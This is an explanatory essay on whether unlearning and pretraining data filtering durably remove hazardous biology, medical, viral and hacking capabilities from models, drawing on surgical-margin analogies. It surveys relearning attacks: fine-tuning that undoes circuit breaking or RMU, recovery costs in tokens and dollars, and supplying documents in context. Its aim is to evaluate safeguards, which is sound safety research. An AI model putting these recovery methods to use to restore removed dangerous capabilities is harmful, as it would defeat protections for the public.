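Even a model that otherwise works well can pass one relearning test and fail another. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduced JensUn, one of the methods that Peleg and colleagues later tested. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of five forgotten topics, a model treated with JensUn answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. But in another test, retraining on text that did not contain the forgotten facts raised a score for forgotten knowledge to 58%.

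Doctors have estimates of how often blood tests miss residual cancer, but nobody knows how often relearning tests miss knowledge left in a model. Deeb and Roger hid birthdays in chosen layers, and a tester could estimate the miss rate in a similar way, by hiding many facts by different methods and counting how many the test recovers. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if unlearning hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts would then not reveal the others.

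Skills are harder still to test, because they do not divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where practice on one set of exercises improves performance on the rest. A model that had lost the skill would also improve with practice, so good results on new exercises would be weak evidence that the skill had survived unlearning. The same is probably true of the practical judgement needed for weapons work. For such skills, a tester needs the retrained reference to tell recovery from ordinary learning.

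## Whether removing more makes recovery harder

Surgeons learned how wide to cut around a melanoma by randomly assigning patients to narrow or wide margins and comparing deaths. The equivalent experiment on AI models would remove the same target knowledge each time, vary how much related knowledge is removed with it, and compare how hard the target is to recover. Researchers have run only a few such experiments, and most used data filtering instead of unlearning. Filtering is more like preventing a tumour than removing one, but it suits this question well because the developer knows which documents the model never saw.

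A slow recovery matters to anyone who wants to restore the capability, but it does not prove that the weights retain none of it, as Rosati's examples showed.

### Biology with and without its neighbours

Shilov and colleagues ran the closest thing to a margin trial when they compared two filters for keeping biology out of models trained on Wikipedia. The models had 254 million parameters, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The filtered models trained for as many steps as an unfiltered one, so they spent more time on the remaining text.

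The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps and the strictly filtered model 350. When they applied RMU to a model that had learned biology, it needed only 50 steps.

Leaving out three more fields therefore added 25 steps to recovery, or about 8%. Even this small gain is uncertain, because all the reported figures are multiples of 25 and the gap may be a single interval between measurements. By contrast, keeping biology out from the start, instead of applying RMU afterwards, added 275 steps.

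The weak filter may have left little for a wider one to add. The 325 fine-tuning steps supplied about 85 million tokens of biology (about 260,000 per step), compared with about 137 million in the original training data (3.7% of 3.7 billion). A model that needs more than half as much biology text as the original training data contained to catch up is learning much of the subject from scratch. Removing chemistry and medicine as well could slow relearning by taking out stray biology or background knowledge that makes biology easier to learn. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

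The strict filter, which corresponds to the wider margin, also did more damage to neighbouring fields. Before fine-tuning, the strictly filtered model was worse at biology than the weakly filtered one, but it had lost a disproportionate amount of medicine, chemistry and environmental science. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two filters at equal performance in those fields, the weak filter had suppressed more biology. Even the weak filter left the model somewhat worse in those fields than the unfiltered one. In more distant subjects, such as history and geography, both filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one because they had trained on more of that material.

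### Confining biology to a few weights

Shilov and colleagues also developed a method that tries to control where a model stores the target. They call it Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Before training, they reserved a small part of every layer for biology: 64 of the 4,096 units in its MLP, and one of its 32 attention heads, which carry information between words. Training then handled the articles in three ways:

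1. **Articles labelled as biology:** the developer computes the gradients as usual but sets them to zero outside the reserved part, so only the reserved weights change.
2. **A tenth of the other articles:** the developer switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to predict this text without them.
3. **All remaining articles:** training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes whatever they held.

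A filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if the article mixes biology with other subjects. With SGTM, the model can train on all of it, and most of the biology should still end up in the reserved weights.

An experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish suggests that this works. The researchers made Spanish the target and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Judging by the gradients, this was probably because labelled stories had already taught the reserved weights Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish stories mainly changed those same weights. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

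In the Wikipedia experiment, the SGTM model needed 350 steps to recover the removed knowledge, the same as the strictly filtered model. Unlike that model, it had trained on the articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, and it kept more of that knowledge. If the result is reliable, a developer can make removed knowledge as hard to recover as a wide margin would, while losing less of the related knowledge within that margin.

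Some of that resistance may come from the SGTM model being slightly weaker overall. SGTM needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned weakly filtered models from earlier in training, when their general performance matched that of the SGTM model. Later in fine-tuning, the SGTM model recovered at about the same rate as its weakly filtered counterpart.

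### Two filters for hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues worked with much larger models, of 6.9 billion parameters, and with a target closer to a real hazard. Their models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more specialised and higher-quality material. They compared two filters:

- **Strong filter:** the word list alone decided what to drop in both phases, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase.
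- **Weak filter:** the main phase was identical, but in the final phase a classifier rechecked the documents that the word list had flagged, and the filter removed only 5.0%.

They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. Neither filtered model reached the unfiltered model's score on WMDP. Recovery would therefore take more than 300 million tokens for both, and the test cannot show whether it would take more after the strong filter than after the other one.

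Models protected after training did much worse. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a finished model's activations on target text. A small amount of fine-tuning brought the protected model's WMDP score back to about that of the unfiltered model. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the protection, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

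Before fine-tuning, the wider ("strong") filter showed little advantage over the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of word list and classifier across the two phases. Average accuracy on hazardous biology was between 29.9% and 31.0% with all four, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. The strong filter did slightly better than the weak one on one question format and slightly worse on the other. It also lowered the MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the weak filter left it at 44.8%.

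In a summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless conclude that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. They had removed almost a tenth of the training data with little effect on most general benchmarks. This is a good reason to think that a wide filter does little harm, at least to abilities far from biology, but it is not evidence that removing more data makes recovery harder.

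O'Brien and colleagues could find no larger fine-tuning attack than this one in published work on models of at least a billion parameters, but they do not consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be scarcer, and note that WMDP's texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. The number of tokens needed for recovery may therefore understate the difficulty for someone who has to collect the text first.

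### Whole documents or single tokens

A developer can also narrow the margin by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medicine out of language models while preserving biology. Their document classifier marked 18% of the training documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

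The comparison used models with 521 million parameters and thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology performance less than the other approach did. In a separate series of token filters, removing more tokens gave a better balance between losing medicine and keeping other knowledge, provided the model was large enough, but it also lowered performance in every subject.

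The range from 3% to 50% is far wider than the difference between O'Brien's two filters. But Rathi and Radford measured only how well the models across this range predicted text. They ran their relearning tests at one standard threshold for each type of filter, so their results don't show whether raising the amount removed makes recovery harder.

In those tests, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering made recovery take 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU did. The result for token filtering depended on how they treated the medical tokens:

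- **Loss masking** lets the model read medical tokens but never trains it to predict them. Recovery took three times as many tokens as with RMU.
- **Removal** also hides the medical tokens behind a placeholder, so the model never reads them. Recovery took 13 times as many tokens as with RMU.

Both versions select the same tokens, so a wider margin cannot explain the roughly fourfold difference between them. A model can evidently learn something about medical words when they appear in its context, even if it is never trained to predict them.

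How poorly a model predicted medical text before fine-tuning was a poor guide to its recovery. The RMU model started out far worse than the model trained with removal, but it improved steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps.

### The 7,000-fold figure

Rathi and Radford also report that token removal slows learning in the medical domain by a factor of more than 7,000. This figure concerns the computation used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, not the difficulty of recovering the removed knowledge.

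They begin with a filtered model and measure its loss on medical text. They then estimate how much computation an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If C_f is the computation spent on the filtered model and C_b is the computation the ordinary model needs, then

slowdown = C_f / C_b

A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. In this set-up, larger models also train on proportionally more text, so computation grows roughly with the square of model size. The ordinary model would therefore have about 1.8 billion / √7,000 parameters, or roughly 22 million, making it around 80 times smaller than the filtered model.

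The figure shows how little medicine the model has learned by the end of pretraining. Someone who fine-tunes it does not have to repeat the pretraining, because the model already handles English, biology and many other subjects and only has to learn the missing medicine. The gap between the methods is therefore much larger in slowdown than in difficulty of recovery. Document filtering had a slowdown of about 30, so token removal was more than 200 times better on that measure, but it made recovery only about nine times harder than document filtering did.

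Rathi and Radford tested the effect of timing by training models of up to 521 million parameters normally at first and introducing loss masking later. Measured by slowdown, the filter was about ten times less effective when they waited until 40% of the way through training.

### Suppression during pretraining

A developer can filter out the target documents and also use them to train the model against the target. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this with medicine as the target, in models of up to about one billion parameters. They first used a wide document filter to remove the most medical fifth of the training text. The filter caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

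For suppression, they used the most strongly medical of the removed documents, equal to 5% of the original text. Every 50 training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on these documents, with a learning rate three or five times the ordinary one, depending on the model. Gradient ascent on a finished model is easily undone. Here, ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and can repair damage to other subjects. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

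Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. In the largest model, recovery took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone, 0.15 million after document filtering and RMU, 0.23 million after token filtering, and 2.09 million after document filtering and suppression. Adding suppression to document filtering increased the number of tokens needed threefold in the smallest model and about twentyfold in the largest.

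Comparing gradient ascent during and after pretraining helps isolate the effect of timing, because little else differs. In a model with 521 million parameters, the researchers applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining, with a penalty that kept the model's other predictions close to the original. Recovery then took about 5% more tokens than after filtering alone. When they applied gradient ascent during pretraining, recovery took 13.5 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

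Starting suppression earlier was not always better. In the same model, starting it 60% of the way through pretraining made recovery 16 times as hard as filtering alone did, but it did more damage to biology than suppression from the start. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, a model may not yet separate medicine from other subjects well enough for suppression to affect only medicine.

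### Damage to biology without extra protection

Glarou and Jaggi also measured the effect on biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep. They recorded the loss on correct answers to biology exam questions, where a higher loss means a worse model. Compared with no filtering, suppression raised the largest model's loss by 0.59, and token filtering raised it by 1.01. Suppression made recovery about nine times harder than token filtering did, while damaging biology less.

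This advantage appeared only in the largest model. In the 521-million-parameter model, the two methods damaged biology about equally, and in the two smaller models suppression did more damage. The researchers also used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering in the largest model, which may explain part of the change.

A test of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, gives more direct evidence on whether losing adjacent knowledge protects a model. The optimiser adjusts each step using a running record of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and suppression. Using a single record for both damaged the model's biology knowledge far more.

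| Model | Records | Increase in loss on biology papers | Recovery cost compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | Separate | 0.57 | 1.66 times |
| 113 million parameters | Shared | 25.60 | 1.62 times |
| 224 million parameters | Separate | 2.02 | 3.35 times |
| 224 million parameters | Shared | 54.10 | 2.47 times |

The models with shared records had become useless at predicting biology papers and much worse at predicting medical papers. Yet they recovered medicine at least as quickly as the less damaged models, and nearly all of the additional medical loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, but the differences in damage are very large. The result fits Sondej and Yang's finding that careless damage to general concepts is the easiest part of unlearning to reverse.

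Some evidence favours a wider target. In the model with 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi limited suppression to the medical tokens within each document. Recovery then took between 2.4 and 2.9 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with about 3.05 times when they suppressed whole documents. They suspect that token-labelling errors explain part of the difference. Suppressing whole documents may have helped because it covered medical text that the token labels missed, which is the usual argument for a margin.

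### The recovery costs side by side

The table brings the relearning results together. The figures are comparable only within each study.

| Study and target | Method | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million parameters | RMU after training | 50 steps (13 million tokens) |
| | Filter for biology | 325 steps (85 million tokens) |
| | Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 steps (92 million tokens) |
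| | SGTM | 350 steps (92 million tokens) |
| O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous biology, 6.9 billion parameters | Weak filter | More than 300 million tokens |
| | Strong filter | More than 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | RMU after training | 1 (the unit for this study) |
| | Document filter | 1.5 |
| | Token filter, loss masking | 3 |
| | Token filter, removal | 13 |
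| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, about 1 billion parameters | Document filter | 0.10 million tokens |
| | Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| | Token filter, removal | 0.23 million tokens |
| | Document filter with suppression | 2.09 million tokens |

RMU seems to rank differently in the first and last studies because the researchers applied it to different kinds of models. Shilov and colleagues applied it to a model that had learned biology. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to one already trained on filtered text, and it added a little to the filter's protection.

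In these experiments, when and how knowledge was kept out mattered much more than how wide the margin was. Shilov's model took more than six times as long to recover when it had never trained on biology articles as when RMU had scrambled its biology knowledge after training. Adding three neighbouring fields to the filter lengthened recovery by only 8%. Methods applied after training can also remove a great deal and still offer little protection. After Exclusive Unlearning, training on 400 ordinary examples brought back many of the harmful answers.

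Width still matters when a narrow filter misses part of the target. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data, so they chose a wider cut. The pattern is similar in invasive breast cancer, where clearing tumour from the edge is associated with a large benefit and additional millimetres with a small one. But there is much less evidence for this pattern in models. Shilov's experiment compared only two widths. Glarou and Jaggi measured how hard recovery was for token filters that hid between 9.2% and 50% of the training text, but only in a model with 113 million parameters and with a single fine-tuning run for each filter.

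### Different finishing lines

The studies also define recovery differently, which is one reason their token counts differ so much. Shilov and colleagues counted a model as recovered once it predicted Wikipedia's biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues used accuracy on exam questions, and the two studies of medicine used the loss on medical papers.

A model can reach the last of these targets without regaining much useful knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi used about 41,000 tokens in each fine-tuning step, so the 0.10 million tokens needed after document filtering took only two or three steps. That is probably enough for a model to pick up the style and common vocabulary of medical papers, but not to learn much medicine.

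The exam results support this interpretation. Before fine-tuning, the 521-million-parameter filtered model's loss on medical questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. By the time it had caught up on medical papers, the gap had grown to 1.54, because it had become better at predicting the papers but slightly worse at answering the questions.

The advantage of suppression also depends on the endpoint used to judge recovery. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their largest models well beyond the point where they had caught up on medical papers, using up to 16 million tokens. By the end, the models with suppression were no worse at medical questions than those with token filtering, although they were still worse than those with document filtering alone. The ninefold advantage over token filtering therefore did not last on medical questions, the measure closer to practical use.

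Even the same pair of methods can give different results in different studies. In Rathi and Radford's work, recovery took about nine times as many resources after removing medical tokens as after document filtering, but in Glarou and Jaggi's it took only about twice as many. The two studies used different document filters, optimisers and model sizes, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

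### From small models to large ones

These models are all much smaller than frontier systems, and most of the targets are stand-ins for weapons knowledge, such as Wikipedia's biology articles and ordinary medical papers. Even the WMDP questions cover material chosen to be related to the hazard without being dangerous in itself. A broad, well-documented subject such as medicine is also easier to label than a skill that draws on many fields.

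Rathi and Radford found that filtering suppressed medical capabilities more effectively in larger models, as measured by pretraining computation. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to the amount of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi found that the fine-tuning needed to recover after document filtering also fell in absolute terms, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, as the models grew ninefold. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. In that case, a wider filter could be more valuable for a frontier model than these experiments suggest.

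Existing models would allow a better test of margin width. O'Brien and colleagues released another model with 6.9 billion parameters, whose filter removed only 0.9% of documents in the main phase and 2.0% in the final phase, but they left it out of their comparison of filter combinations. If someone fine-tuned it and the strongly filtered model on the same hazardous papers until both matched the unfiltered model, the difference in how much fine-tuning they needed would show the effect of roughly nine times as much filtering in the main phase.

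## Whether the knowledge left behind can rebuild the capability

The comparison with surgery is weakest when a removed capability returns from the knowledge of chemistry, biology or programming that the developer meant to keep. But some cancers also arise from the tissue around an old tumour.

### Tumours that grow from the tissue around them

Some of the mutated DNA that van Houten and colleagues found in clean margins came from precursor lesions, patches that are not yet cancer. Doctors call such a patch a field, and the growth of tumours from it field cancerisation. Pierik, Leemans and Brakenhoff (2021) explain in *Resection Margins in Head and Neck Cancer Surgery* that a field can be much larger than the tumour and usually looks normal to the naked eye. They cite a study of 28 patients in which 36% had a field, and in 25% it reached the surgical margin.

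When researchers grew cells taken from around head and neck tumours, half of the cultures had genetic changes, and some were genetically indistinguishable from invasive cancer. Tumour cells very often grow when injected into mice with weak immune systems, but none of these cultures did. A surgeon can therefore remove the whole tumour and still leave the source of another.

*Genetically altered fields as origin of locally recurrent head and neck cancer* (2004) traced 13 cancers that had come back despite clean margins. Five patients had no genetically altered field, and their first and second tumours were so alike genetically that the second had probably grown from leftover cancer cells. The other eight had a field related to the tumour. In five of them, both tumours seemed to have grown from the field, while the origin was less clear in the other three.

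Cutting out more of the abnormal tissue has not stopped cancer from recurring. Pierik and colleagues describe a trial of 457 patients with early mouth cancer or severe precancerous changes. In one group, surgeons used a light under which abnormal tissue fluoresces differently, and removed whatever looked abnormal. After three years, local recurrence was higher in that group than after surgery under ordinary white light. Pierik and colleagues suspect that most patients have several patches of abnormal tissue, so removing one achieves little. They would prefer a drug that treats the whole lining, but a vitamin A derivative did not reduce second tumours in a trial of 1,190 patients.

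The field of altered tissue around a tumor is still abnormal, so a good enough test could in principle detect it. A model's ordinary chemistry knowledge has no abnormality for a test to detect.

### Telling a recurrence from a new tumour

Doctors have traditionally classified a second tumour by where and when it appears. In head and neck cancer, one that appears within 2 cm and three years of the first counts as a recurrence. Genetic comparison is more direct, because a tumour that descends from the first one inherits its mutations.

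Lightowlers, Roman-Escorza and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic and spatial analysis of local recurrences following risk-adapted breast radiotherapy*, compared tumour pairs from two British breast cancer trials. Their program scores the mutations and breakpoints (where part of a chromosome has been lost or copied) that two tumours share, giving more weight to rare changes. The most frequently mutated gene, PIK3CA, was altered in 40% of the samples, so finding it altered in both tumours is weak evidence that they are related. If two tumours share three independent changes that each occur in 1% of cancers, the chance of a coincidence is about one in a million.

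The program then compares the score with those of artificial pairs, made by matching tumours from different women. If fewer than 1% of artificial pairs score as high, the two tumours count as related. At 5% or more they count as unrelated, and results in between are ambiguous.

In the trial of women at higher risk, 20 of 31 second tumours in the same breast were related to the first, compared with 7 of 21 in the trial of women at lower risk. Related tumours appeared after a median of 29 months and unrelated ones after 66. Among the 26 cases with full scans, the median distance from the old tumour site was similar for related tumours (40 mm) and unrelated ones (37 mm), so a new cancer can evidently arise close to the scar.

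Whether a second tumour is classed as regrowth or as a new cancer also depends on the test. *Phylogenetic analysis of paired breast carcinomas identifies genetic events* (2025) examined second tumours after ductal carcinoma in situ. Detailed sequencing classed 7% as new cancers, while coarser methods, used on other pairs, classed 29% as new. *Genomic analysis defines clonal relationships of ductal carcinoma in situ* found that, among 95 patients, the two tumours were unrelated in 18% and their relationship was ambiguous in 7%. A coarse test may miss genetic changes that the two tumours share, making regrowth from residual disease look like a new cancer.

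A model's answers have no comparable marker of origin. The year 1948 looks the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out, which is why a tester needs the retrained reference. A developer could perhaps create a marker by planting harmless false details in the target documents before training. If the details came back after unlearning, the model must have kept them, because it could not have derived them from true facts. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays work in much the same way.

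### Working out a missing fact

Suppose that a developer removes the fact that Clara is Anna's mother. If the model still knows that Ben is Anna's full brother and that Clara is Ben's mother, it can work out the answer. The more such derivations remain, the harder the fact is to suppress. With k independent derivations that each succeed with probability q,

chance of recovering the fact = 1 − (1 − q)^k

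If five derivations each have a 20% chance of recovering the fact, together they would recover it 67% of the time. Removing three would still leave a 36% chance. But if one retained fact appears in four of the five derivations, deleting that fact alone would lower the chance to 20%. So the best facts to remove are those that many derivations depend on, which may not be the closest in subject. To find them, a developer would need to map how facts follow from one another. This is feasible for family relations but much less so for virology.

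Direct evidence that the remaining knowledge can rebuild a removed capability is limited. Peleg and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgotten facts resurfaced through correlated information, but that work covered only the kinds of relation recorded in YAGO, a database of general facts. Their own indirect questions test something slightly different, because a model that infers which disaster a question describes may then recall the answer from its weights rather than deriving it from other facts.

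Casper and colleagues point to several studies in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces of information scattered through their training data. They leave open whether an unsafe capability could emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter had approved. Results on single facts are a weak guide to whether a model could work out a weapons procedure, because deriving a fact such as a family tie takes one or two steps, while the procedure might take dozens, any of which could fail.

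### Reading the answer in a supplied document

A user can also give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write each question from the abstract of a biology paper. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. The models answered each question once without its abstract and once with it.

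The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They had never trained on most of the relevant material, so they probably succeeded by reading the abstract rather than by using leftover knowledge. No margin around hazardous biology would prevent this unless it also removed the ability to understand a scientific abstract.

Models protected by circuit breaking performed poorly even when given an abstract containing the answer, because the method disrupts how a model processes the subject as well as the knowledge it stores. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

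The test is easy for the attacker because picking an answer out of an abstract takes much less skill than following a long laboratory protocol or noticing that a step is missing. O'Brien and colleagues also note that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. The model adds the most danger when it can explain or combine documents that the user could not understand alone.

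For a closed model, this route can even be useful, because a provider could filter hazardous knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and give only trusted users' sessions access to it.

### Learning the subject again

General skill also helps a model learn a removed subject quickly. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens in models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn by filling in amino acids that have been hidden. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. The worry is that someone could also use them to help design a more dangerous virus.

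Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Their widest filter removed every viral protein and close relatives from other organisms, or 4.8% of the entries. It made the models worse at viral proteins but barely changed their ability to fill in other proteins. The loss grew with model size. Going from the smallest to the largest model improved mutation predictions for viral proteins only 36% as much with filtering as without it, compared with 99% for other proteins.

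The filtered models were poor at inferring viral biology from the rest of biology. When the researchers filtered out only some viral families, performance dropped mainly on those families. Both results are evidence that models can't always rebuild a capability from related knowledge.

To measure relearning, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out of training, and recorded how much computation each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The table lists these amounts in exaFLOPs. One exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations.

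| Model size (parameters) | Filling in viral proteins | Predicting the effects of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery would cost 47 to 79 dollars in rented computing time. Training the largest model from scratch took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and recovery needed less than half a per cent of that.

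The computation needed to rebuild the capability rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Results from the two largest models give little support for this. The bigger one uses 4.1 times as much computation per token. Dividing its 14–24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9, which covers the smaller model's whole range, so the bigger model may have needed no more viral data than the smaller one.

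Some of the recovery was also easy because the models had little to regain. Even without filtering, they were much better at retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, than at other viruses, and most of the loss from filtering was on retroviruses. Filtering barely changed the largest model's mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza. None of these scores measures the ability to make a virus more harmful, and each model comes from a single training run.

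One experiment comes closest to field cancerisation because its extra training data contained nothing the filter would have removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score for viral mutations, a correlation on which 1 would be perfect, rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before the same training. The training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. On a separate set of viral measurements, the harmless data closed only 33% of the gap. Recovering the rest of the capability required the viral proteins themselves.

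Anyone can download those proteins from public databases. Hazardous text is scarcer, but the computation needed to fine-tune a model on it costs little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning attacks would cost about 50 dollars to run.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, also left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

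The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, compared with 57.5 points higher without the removal.

These figures cannot show where the remaining skill came from. Moonshot's filter may have missed attack material, which would be residue in the surgical sense. The model may have learned about weaknesses from texts on defending software, or it may be good enough at reading and testing code to find them without such texts. A score of 81% is consistent with any of these explanations or a mixture of them. A wider filter would help with the missed attack material. It could also remove the defensive texts, but security engineers need the information in them. It would do little about the model's skill at reading code unless Moonshot was willing to sell a model that was worse at programming.

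The earlier Kimi K3 is not a useful control, since it differed in more than the filter. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for its weak hacking results. A US official had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so those outputs would include a lot of programming but few exploits. If this conjecture is right, K3 was strong at general programming but weak at hacking, which would be evidence, though from a different model, against the idea that general skill alone explains the 81%.

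Moonshot could sort the test's tasks by whether they require a particular published technique or only careful reading of code. If the filtered model failed mainly on tasks that require a published technique and still solved the others, its remaining capability would more likely come from general skill than from attack material the filter missed. Auditing the training data for such material would test the second explanation.

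### Rare facts and general skill

A margin makes most sense for a capability that depends on rare facts. Suppose a procedure needs ten facts, the user knows none of them, and a model can recover each one independently with probability r. The chance of recovering all ten is r^10, which is about 11% if r is 0.8 and about 0.1% if r is 0.5. Removal does not have to be perfect, because one missing fact is enough to stop the procedure. The main danger is then target material that the developer failed to label, and removing some of the surrounding documents is a reasonable precaution against it.

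O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model acquires from a small share of its training documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data.

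Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic within a science has not. This may be because a model that knows the rest of the field can learn the niche topic quickly. If so, a wider filter should work better, but widening it made little difference to relearning in Shilov's experiment.

For a general skill, the margin would have to include the skill itself. Casper and colleagues call hacking an unresolved case because attack and defence are so closely intertwined. A developer who wants to keep the defensive use has to rely more on controlling access to the model and monitoring its use, and neither works once the weights are public.

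Weapons expertise probably combines rare facts with ordinary laboratory skill. A developer can try to remove the facts, with a margin wide enough to allow for labelling errors, and leave the skill alone. The protection lasts only while the facts are hard to find elsewhere.
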